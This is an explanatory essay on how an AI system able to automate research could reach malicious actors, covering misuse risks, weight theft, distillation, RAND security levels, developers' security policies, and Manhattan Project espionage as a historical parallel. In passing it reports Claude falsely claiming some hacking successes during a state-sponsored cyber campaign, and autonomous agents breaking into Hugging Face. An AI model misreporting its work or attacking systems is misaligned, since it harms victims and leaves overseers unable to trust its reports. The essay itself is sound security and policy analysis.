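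*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and calls inexperience a weak defence, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it.

Neither study covered everything an attacker would have to do. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's research on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to find without attracting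 attention.

An attack that takes many steps is still hard to complete if AI helps with only one of them. If an attack has five independent steps and a group has a 30% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. If AI makes one step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 0.34%. If it does the same for every step, the chance rises to 1.3%, more than five times the original figure. A chatbot that explains procedures is closer to the first case. An AI that could also design the agent, interpret failed experiments and plan the purchases would be closer to the second, and a system able to do research might provide that broader help.

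Such a system might not need much compute either. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. It adds that relatively small models can do this kind of work if they have good biological data. Data and laboratory work may therefore be greater obstacles than compute for a small group with few chips.

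Cyberattacks require much less physical work, and the evidence that AI can carry them out is more direct. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though some of the successes Claude reported were false. By the following spring, Anthropic had decided against a general release of its model Mythos Preview. According to Delaney and colleagues, this was because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no human attacker directing them.

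These cases show that AI can do much of a skilled hacker's work, but none of them had a comparison group, so they don't show how much better a novice does with AI than without it. The attackers in the 2025 campaign were probably already professionals, and the Hugging Face agents came from a company with far more compute than a small group could afford.

### Why defence may keep pace in cyber and lag in biology

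Defenders can use AI too, but whether that is enough depends on how quickly they can act on what it finds. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace in largely digital fields, since AI can speed up both. If a model can find a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can run the same model on its own code and send users a fix within days. The flaw is then useless against everyone who has installed the update. Defenders can also get a head start if a developer gives them a new model first, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

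Using AI to repair software flaws works less well for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators may leave known flaws there for years or decades. Some systems can't stop running for an update, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. AI can write the repair, but somebody still has to find a safe time to install it or replace the equipment. Attackers need only one flaw that the operator missed, and AI could help them search thousands of systems at once, so infrastructure may become more vulnerable even as the same model makes browsers safer.

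Most of biology is more like the water plant. Nobody can send an update to eight billion human bodies, so even a vaccine that AI designed in a day would take far longer to reach people. Chan and colleagues warn that the order in which capabilities arrive could make this worse, for example if models that can help with biological weapons appear before adequate safeguards against misuse.

Governments can do some of this work in advance. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Spending before an outbreak can shorten the delay in responding to a new virus, but the response will still be slower than a software update.

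Physical work also slows down the attacker, which is why the laboratory trial is somewhat reassuring. But the attacker has to succeed in only one laboratory, and can take months or years if nobody notices. Defenders have to do their physical work across whole populations after the release, when more people die with each week of delay.

This difference between fields also limits the argument for spreading AI widely to keep power in check. If many states and companies have similar systems, it is harder for any one of them to dominate the rest, but a system is also more likely to reach one of Bostrom's 800 people. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a dual-use technology spread freely where defence has the advantage, and restrict it where attack has the advantage and the harm could be catastrophic. That rule is hard to apply to a system that can do research in both kinds of field, because the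 same weights could help one person repair a browser and another design a biological virus.

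## How could such a system reach a malicious actor?

A developer can refuse to sell a research system to people it distrusts, but those people may get one anyway. They could steal the model's weights or learn the methods behind it. They could also train their own model on the system's answers, which is called distillation. Or they could download a similar open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy. A government or a large company could build such a system independently.

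| Route | What the actor gains | What the actor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The complete model, with nobody monitoring its use | Chips to run it, and the developer's later improvements |
| Stolen algorithmic secrets | Better or cheaper ways to build models, perhaps for several generations | A finished model, and the chips, data and engineers to train one |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | Abilities the developer blocks or keeps internal, and a good model to train |
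| Open-weight release | A complete model, legally and for free | Chips, and whatever the most advanced closed models can do that open ones can't yet |
| Independent development | A model, and the knowledge to improve it | Often the money, chips and staff to begin |

Better security at the developer can prevent theft and make distillation harder. It does nothing about a model that somebody else publishes or builds.

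### Stolen weights

Stealing weights saves a thief most of the cost of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied either model's weights would have needed only chips to run it and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which the thief might have worked out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. At that price, the 500,000 tokens that a model uses on a one-day research task would cost less than $2.50.

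A leading model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them harder to steal. Few employees need to read the whole file, so a developer can keep a small number of copies and let staff use them only through software that never outputs the weights. It can also limit how fast data leaves the machines. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware limits transfers to one megabyte per second, copying it takes 23 days, and somebody may notice in that time. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to fail against thieves and hinder legitimate users.

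RAND's scale for this kind of protection has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes how strong an attacker the developer can probably withstand, and RAND defines the attackers by their staff, time and budget.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
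| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies and company insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure behind them |
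| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge |

The most capable states can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, so an AI company doesn't have to be a state's top priority to become a target. The attacker's capability makes a large difference even to a single step. For example, RAND (2024) says in its press release for the study that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance.

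Protection becomes more inconvenient at each level. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, it gives fewer people access and sets up a programme to detect employees who might steal the weights. At SL4, it stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. At SL5, it keeps all weights on a network with no outside connection, except the copies that serve customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that standard products could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A first *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, but its requirements are hard to meet.

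The upper levels are also less certain than the table suggests. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### How secure are the leading developers?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

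An anonymous rating is weak evidence by itself, but Gupta notes that Anthropic had already called its protections insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. In the same August risk report, the company said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. SL3 is the first level that should stop insiders, so a company slightly below it might withstand an ordinary criminal and still lose its weights to one of its own researchers.

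Rosen said better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. These measures would slow the work of improving models, so a company that adopted them alone might fall behind its competitors. *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that security experts blame the weak protection on this trade-off, on cost and on a lack of government involvement. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its security expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies themselves could do much more and that the government should make them do it.

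By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two. Its examples are a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that appeared in early 2024. The public found out about both because anyone could download the weights.

A thief who publishes or openly sells the weights reveals the theft, so RAND's short list suggests that criminals were not regularly putting leading models on the open market at the time. The list is only slight evidence that no state has secretly stolen one. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a government that runs the copy in its own data centre has no reason to tell anyone. According to RAND, most intrusions by highly skilled groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks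 they knew of had never become public. None of this shows that a state has stolen a leading model.

### Stolen methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting methods was more urgent than protecting weights. The weights of that year's models would soon be out of date, but researchers were already developing the methods that would later produce far more powerful systems. A rival who stole those methods could keep using them, even if better security a few years later protected the new weights.

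Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen methods can be worth more than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A rival that had stolen this method before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

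The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, as methods improved. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with an eighth of the compute that published methods would require. The thief would still need that compute, along with data and engineers who understood the methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without these could sell the methods to a buyer who had the compute, data and engineers.

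Other methods are useful even to a small group. Developers improve a finished model with extra training or with software that helps it plan and use tools, which often costs little compared with the original training run. A few people could apply such a method to an open-weight model. A group that could never train a leading model might gain more from combining a stolen technique with a freely downloaded model than from having either alone.

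Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, and the 20 experts they consulted worried most about human contact, including employees revealing something at a conference or in casual conversation. Even the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough that someone could have revealed it in an overheard phone call.

The study therefore recommends dividing knowledge among employees so that none of them knows all the important methods. This would slow research, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several fields. To withstand leading state agencies, a company might also have to restrict its researchers' foreign travel, make them report relationships and let them work remotely only from approved places. Against a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, it might even need living quarters on site. The experts largely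 agreed about the drawbacks and the security benefits, but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

Automated research makes it harder to divide knowledge in this way. An AI that works on all of a company's code can reveal a method to an employee who has no permission to see it. If the company also trains the AI on its private code and documents, the weights may contain many of the methods. A thief who copied them would then have a model that could use those methods to do research. Aschenbrenner's reason for protecting methods first would be much weaker, because stealing the weights would be one of the best ways to steal the methods.

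One employee with ordinary access can take valuable information out of a wealthy and experienced company, as a case at Google shows. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly involved with technology companies in China. Google did not discover most of the copying until months later. The stolen secrets would help someone build the computing systems that AI runs on, but they did not include a leading model. The case doesn't show how many other employees have done the same without getting caught.

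Some people claim that foreign spies have already penetrated AI laboratories. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in March 2024 that he assumed China was downloading American laboratories' research and code every night. He based this on how poor he thought their security was, and did not point to a particular break-in.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government. Soviet spies worked inside the wartime atomic bomb project without its leaders noticing, so undetected espionage at an AI company would not be surprising. But weak security only gives spies an opportunity, and doesn't show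 that any have used it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a company sends a model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers often do this with their own systems to make a small, cheap version of a large model. A competitor can do it without permission, and without breaking into the developer's systems, by posing as an ordinary customer.

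In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that AI companies based in China were distilling leading American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the aim as capturing a model's outputs and understanding how it reasons, then using this to train a different model. Anthropic has put such activity at 28.8 million queries. China denies the accusations.

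Anthropic can count the queries it receives, but it has to infer who sent them and why. It also competes with Chinese AI companies and benefits if governments restrict them. The agencies' warning makes the general accusation more credible, because the agencies can draw on intelligence that a company lacks, but it does not establish how much the distillers gained.

The 28.8 million queries are a small number for a large AI provider. At 1,000 tokens per answer, they would come to about 0.3% of what OpenAI can generate in a day. A distiller who spread them over several months and many accounts would be hard to detect. The same amount of text would cover about 58,000 one-day research tasks. That might be enough to teach another model some of the habits of a good researcher, such as how to check a surprising result, though it is unclear how well such skills would transfer. Most of the experts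 RAND interviewed in 2024 were very unsure how feasible distillation and other AI-specific attacks were.

Distillation is a greater danger for systems on sale than for a research system that a company reserves for its own staff, because a distiller can learn only from a model's outputs. A developer that sells access can make distillation harder by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, refusing questions about weapons and limiting the number of queries from each account. If it keeps its best research system internal, it gives up the revenue from selling access, but outsiders have nothing to distil until the developer releases a model with similar abilities.

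### Open-weight models and independent development

A malicious actor can wait for somebody to publish a model that is good enough. Downloading it is legal, and the actor can rent chips to run it without having to hide a stolen file.

The length of the wait depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models had taken between 5 and 22 months to match the best closed models, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it estimated the average lag at about three months on its combined capabilities index. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, so they are only a rough guide to the current lag. If a closed model able to automate AI research came out in January 2027, then with a lag in this range, a comparable open model would follow between April 2027 and November 2028, if somebody chose to publish it.

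These estimates compare models that the public can use. If a developer keeps its best model internal for six months, open models are six months further behind the best model than the estimates indicate. Benchmarks may also make open models look closer than they are, since a model can do well on short test questions and still fail at a research project that takes days. But an older model may be good enough for a particular attack.

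Independent development requires the most resources, and no security measure at another company can prevent it. Better methods can greatly reduce the compute needed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for V3's final training run, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A terrorist group could not afford this, though a government easily could.

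An independent developer can also save time by using the other routes. It might start with a published model, improve that model by distilling a competitor's system, and hire people who remember useful methods. Protecting the weights of one leading model would delay such a developer but not stop it.

### What have developers promised to do?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a policy on how to protect models that can automate AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, had the strictest rule on paper. Its "High" threshold applied to a model that helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, and required security controls to match. Its "Critical" threshold applied to a model that can fully automate AI research, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security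 controls.

Google's policy leaves more room for judgement. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, recommended particularly high security for models with advanced AI research abilities. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that version 3.0 of the framework required Security Level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. The next version raised the standard for misuse risks, such as help with weapons, to "Security Level 2+", which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

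But that version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also allows exceptions to the recommended levels. Google can accept the risk of a model with critical research abilities without reaching the recommended security level if it otherwise considers the security adequate. One possible reason is that Google protects the model at least as well as others protect similar models. If every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' SL3 protection to justify its own. Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the dangers. Anyone could then get the weights without stealing them.

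Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once models can automate AI research, every leading developer be able to argue convincingly that stealing the weights would not make even a team backed by a major state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4. Developers should also be able to make the same argument about malicious insiders, including their own chief executives.

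Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 in its plan for itself. The company intends to fund ambitious security research, keep full records of its important AI development work and use AI to search those records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. It also plans to publish risk reports that an outside expert has reviewed. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind less careful developers.

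The gap between the recommendation and the plan already matters. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold for automated research. Its policy recommends about SL4 security for the industry at that threshold. Less than a month later, the Financial Times reported that the company was at SL3 or just below.

Anthropic's argument for acting together is sound when several companies have equally good models, because a thief who can't break into one company can try the next. It is much weaker for a company that is ahead of the others, because its competitors have no equally good model to steal. Whether a thief can get its best model depends on that company's own security.

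## How did the secrets of the atomic bomb reach the Soviet Union?

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had powers over its staff that no AI company has. It put its main laboratory in the desert at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and read the scientists' letters. It had some suspects at other sites drafted into the army to remove them from secret work. Yet *The Soviet Program Takes Root* recounts that the head of the Soviet bomb programme received a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb in October 1945, three months after the first test explosion.

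### How the project kept its secrets

About 500,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, divided the work into compartments so that most workers knew only what their own jobs required. Security officers listened to telephone calls, invented cover stories for the factories and investigated careless talk.

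The project also hid its spending in budgets that did not say what the money was for, and most members of Congress did not know the project existed. The historical essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that Groves feared Congress would cut off the money if it discovered how much he was spending, or would put the project's leaders through long investigations after the war.

Investigators on the atomic bomb project handled over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. In *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports these figures from the project's declassified official history. Most of the 1,500 seem to have been accidents. An employee who had talked too freely usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

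Some suspected leaks were false alarms. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, the material used in one of the bombs. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

These figures include only what the investigators noticed, and the most damaging leaks came from people whom nobody at Los Alamos suspected. So while the figures are good evidence that the project took gossip seriously, they are little help in judging how well it kept out spies.

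### How the Soviet Union found out

The first leak came from London almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. In September 1941, Soviet intelligence received a summary of the MAUD report, a secret British study of how to build an atomic bomb. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, though Cairncross later denied it. Donald Maclean, another British official who spied for Moscow, also reported on the bomb at about the same time.

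The British had also sent the report to the United States, but the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Ord concludes that the Soviet Union had the summary at about the same time as the American scientists who needed it, or perhaps slightly earlier.

Another clue came from scientific journals. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American physicists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb. Some of them were withholding results at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to warn Stalin in April 1942. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, so others may have noticed the silence before Flyorov wrote. The Soviets could infer from the silence that the Americans took the bomb seriously, but they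 could not learn from it how to make one.

Spies began to supply Soviet physicists with secrets of the atomic bomb in 1943. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and separating it from the rest is extremely expensive. A nuclear reactor avoids the need for this separation by turning some of the other uranium into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Soviet physicists had mistakenly concluded that a reactor would work only with enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235. When they learned from spies that the British and Americans were planning reactors without enriched uranium, they went back to the problem and solved it almost immediately. They also learned from spies that plutonium would work in a bomb.

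After spies passed on the news about plutonium, Soviet physicists turned to an article that American physicists had published in 1940, before the restrictions on publishing had fully taken hold. The article described the discovery of a closely related element, and the Soviet physicists had overlooked it for three years. The spies gave them secret information and also helped them see which published work was important.

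### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

Klaus Fuchs was one of the most valuable of the spies. He had joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany because he thought it was resisting the Nazis when other parties were not. He fled to Britain in 1933, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990) note in *The H-Bomb* that he made no secret of his communist activities there. Such activities were common among students and did not stop the British from hiring him for secret atomic research in 1941.

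Fuchs offered to help Soviet intelligence that year. He always maintained that he did so only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, when he would have been helping an ally against Hitler. The writer Frank Close suggests he made the offer earlier, while Stalin and Hitler were still partners, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*.

In 1944, Fuchs went to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists and joined the division that did the theoretical work on the bomb. Restricting each scientist to part of the project did little to stop him, because his job required him to understand how the whole weapon worked. He passed on a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium inwards, a method called implosion. He also reported how much bomb material the Americans were producing and how they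 separated uranium.

Fuchs later said that he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and one for spying. His colleagues did not suspect that he was a spy. British and American investigators identified him only in 1949, after codebreakers in a programme called Venona had read Soviet telegrams from the war. He confessed in January 1950, having also spied on Britain's own bomb programme.

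Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in the autumn of 1944. He gave the Soviet Union a description of the implosion bomb and information about how to purify plutonium. His material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it gave Soviet leaders a separate source for the same design, which was useful because they worried that the FBI might be feeding them false information.

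In old age, Hall said he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb. In *Why spy?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) is suspicious of this explanation. He points out that it was easier to talk about the balance of power in the 1990s than in 1944, and suspects that a clever teenager's arrogance played a part. But notes from the Soviet intelligence archives show that Hall gave much the same reason at the time, telling his contact that the Soviet Union should follow the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Arrogance may still have made him willing to act on this belief alone.

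The FBI learned about Hall from Venona in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing under questioning. The telegrams were the main evidence against him, and the government did not want to reveal in court that it could read them. Hall had also used a different courier from the other two, so nobody who had already confessed could testify against him. The government never charged him, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s.

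David Greenglass was an army machinist who worked on parts of the implosion bomb. He passed on information about the explosives and the device that starts the nuclear reaction, as well as a physical sample of part of the triggering mechanism. His wife carried messages to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who already ran a spy ring. Greenglass later said he had been "young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist." After the war, Soviet intelligence offered to pay his tuition at the University of Chicago so he could return to atomic research, but the university rejected him. The FBI reached him in 1950 through Harry Gold, who had been a courier for both him and Fuchs.

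None of the three knew that the other two were spying. There were other spies, and historians have not identified all of them. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried away, and Soviet intelligence never learned who it was. Historians did not publicly identify another spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019, according to The Moscow Times article *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*.

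### Why security did not stop them

Wellerstein notes that Groves's officers tapped telephones and opened letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos. They did better elsewhere. In 1943 they discovered that Soviet agents were trying to contact physicists in Berkeley, California. They put those physicists under surveillance and moved some of them into the army. The following year, the project dismissed several employees in Chicago whom the FBI suspected of passing on secrets.

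One likely reason for the difference is who made the first approach. If a Soviet officer went looking for a physicist, the FBI could follow the officer. Fuchs and Hall volunteered. Couriers such as Gold, a chemist whom nobody was watching, then carried their information so that the scientists did not have to meet Soviet officials.

Groves told Congress after the war that his security staff had concentrated on preventing indiscretions rather than finding disloyal employees. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies but disliked each other. The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the United States was openly sending it huge quantities of equipment and industrial information. A scientist who thought the Soviets deserved to know about the bomb could see spying as an extension of this help.

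Better vetting might have kept Fuchs out, since his politics were known. But many of the best physicists sympathised with communism, and the project was in a hurry and could not easily do without them. OSTI considers it highly unlikely that the project could have kept every spy out. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, fewer than 0.1% of employees were Soviet spies, yet they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Even vetting that rejected 99 out of 100 spies could have let Fuchs through.

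### What the United States revealed itself

A few days after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the date as 11 August, while Ord gives 12 August. The report explained the main methods of separating uranium and how reactors worked and made plutonium, but it did not mention implosion.

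Groves, who cared more about security than almost anyone, supported publication. Tens of thousands of people were about to leave the project, and journalists were already asking questions. An official report would show employees exactly what they could discuss and what remained secret. Some officials also believed that the public in a democracy had a right to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union could easily learn most of the report's contents anyway.

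Ord thinks the report did little for the Soviet Union beyond confirming what its spies had supplied. The historian Michael Gordin considers it more useful, and in *Red Cloud at Dawn* he describes it as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers who were new to nuclear technology. Both can be right, because only a few leading scientists had access to the stolen documents, so the published report could still be useful to everyone else on the project.

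The report also revealed one secret by accident. The first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the nuclear reaction build up and can shut the reactor down. The editors removed it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the problem.

The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed that an atomic bomb was possible. Before then, a government had to decide whether to spend a fortune without knowing if the weapon would work or if building it would take years or decades. If it gave up too early, it would lose everything it had spent. After Hiroshima, the Soviet government knew that enough money and effort would produce a bomb, and it immediately expanded its programme.

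In the late 1940s, many American scientists argued that this had been the only real secret, because nature is the same everywhere and other physicists could rediscover the rest. Generals such as Groves replied that a bomb also depended on countless industrial techniques, and that hiding these would make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build. Wellerstein points out that the two sides had different ideas of what secrecy was for. The scientists were right that it could not preserve the American monopoly forever, but the generals only wanted to delay the Soviet bomb.

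### How much time did espionage save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans tested theirs. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the test forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and Ord reports that estimates of one to two years are common. David Holloway, who wrote a leading history of the Soviet programme, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without American secrets, which implies that espionage saved it roughly two to three years.

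American forecasts from 1946 provide a rough check on Holloway's dates, because none of them took espionage into account. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that another country could have the bomb in about five years, or around 1951. According to a CIA history, US intelligence predicted that October that the Soviet Union would produce one between 1950 and 1953. Both forecasts are close to Holloway's dates, but the forecasters knew very little about Soviet industry, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

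Gordin doubts that espionage necessarily saved any time, because Soviet scientists did not trust what the spies sent and laboriously checked it and adapted it to their own needs. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to measure, because the scientists redid all the work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Gordin does accept that the spies greatly reduced uncertainty, which mattered to the programme's leaders because they had reason to believe that Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed.

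The shortage of uranium is the strongest reason to doubt the larger estimates. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. The Soviet Union had only a couple of tonnes in 1943, and the type of reactor it later wanted to build needed about 50. Gordin concludes that the uranium shortage, damaged industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet programme most. Stalin made up for some of this by forcing the economy to serve the project and taking factories from the countries his army had occupied.

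A bomb can't be built until both the design and enough material are ready. If, for example, Soviet physicists could have worked out the design without spies by 1948, but would not have had enough plutonium until the summer of 1949, the stolen design would have saved no time. Extra uranium would have helped directly, and Soviet troops found some in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, said that this uranium allowed their first plutonium reactor to start about a year earlier. That is nearly as long as the lowest estimate of the time saved by all the spying.

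But the spies also helped the Soviet Union work around its poor uranium ore. Extracting enough uranium-235 from that ore for a simple uranium bomb would have been slow and expensive. The ore was adequate for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needed the far more difficult implosion design, which Fuchs and Hall supplied. Groves's control of uranium would have delayed the Soviet bomb more if his project had kept that design secret.

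The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union two years, mainly because it learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of from the Smyth Report in August 1945. That may be too high, because the Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, and too little uranium for a large reactor, so it could not have made full use of the early start. A saving of one or two years seems most plausible, though these estimates are all historians' judgements.

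Even if spying saved the Soviets only a year or two, it may have affected events well beyond the weapons programme. Without the spies, Stalin might not have had a bomb by 1950, when he agreed to support a North Korean invasion of the South. He had refused in 1948 because he feared American intervention, and he changed his mind partly because he expected his bomb to deter the Americans.

### What did Fuchs reveal about the hydrogen bomb?

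The hydrogen bomb is a useful test of what a spy can pass on, because the Americans did not yet know how to build one while Fuchs was at Los Alamos. A hydrogen bomb gets energy from fusing light atoms, and it uses an atomic bomb to start the fusion. The early American design, the Super, relied on the atomic bomb's heat to ignite liquid hydrogen fuel. Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super in April 1946 and left Los Alamos two months later.

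In 1950, calculations at Los Alamos showed that the Super would probably not work. The physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a successful approach early in 1951, when they realised that an atomic bomb could compress the fuel as well as heat it. By then Fuchs was in a British prison, so he could not have passed on their design. Hirsch and Mathews quote a secret 1952 memorandum in which Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, argued that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure."

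Documents from the Soviet archives show that in 1948 Fuchs gave his contacts a version of the Super, an early hydrogen bomb design, with a more complicated igniter. In this igniter, which he had proposed in 1946, radiation from an atomic bomb compressed a second stage. The Super would still have failed, but compression by radiation later became central to the successful design. The Soviet Union therefore had an important part of that design three years before Teller and Ulam's breakthrough, but its scientists did not conclude until early 1954 that they could make a bomb this way. They could not learn from Fuchs's report which part was important, because neither he nor the Americans knew.

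His information had a more immediate effect on how Soviet research was organised, as it led the government to set up a new theoretical group in 1948, which included the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov suggested a different design, the "Layer Cake", which alternated layers of hydrogen fuel and uranium. According to *The Soviet Response*, a test in August 1953 produced an explosion equivalent to 400,000 tonnes of TNT. The bomb was small enough for an aircraft to carry, but the design limited how much fuel it could hold and therefore how powerful it could be.

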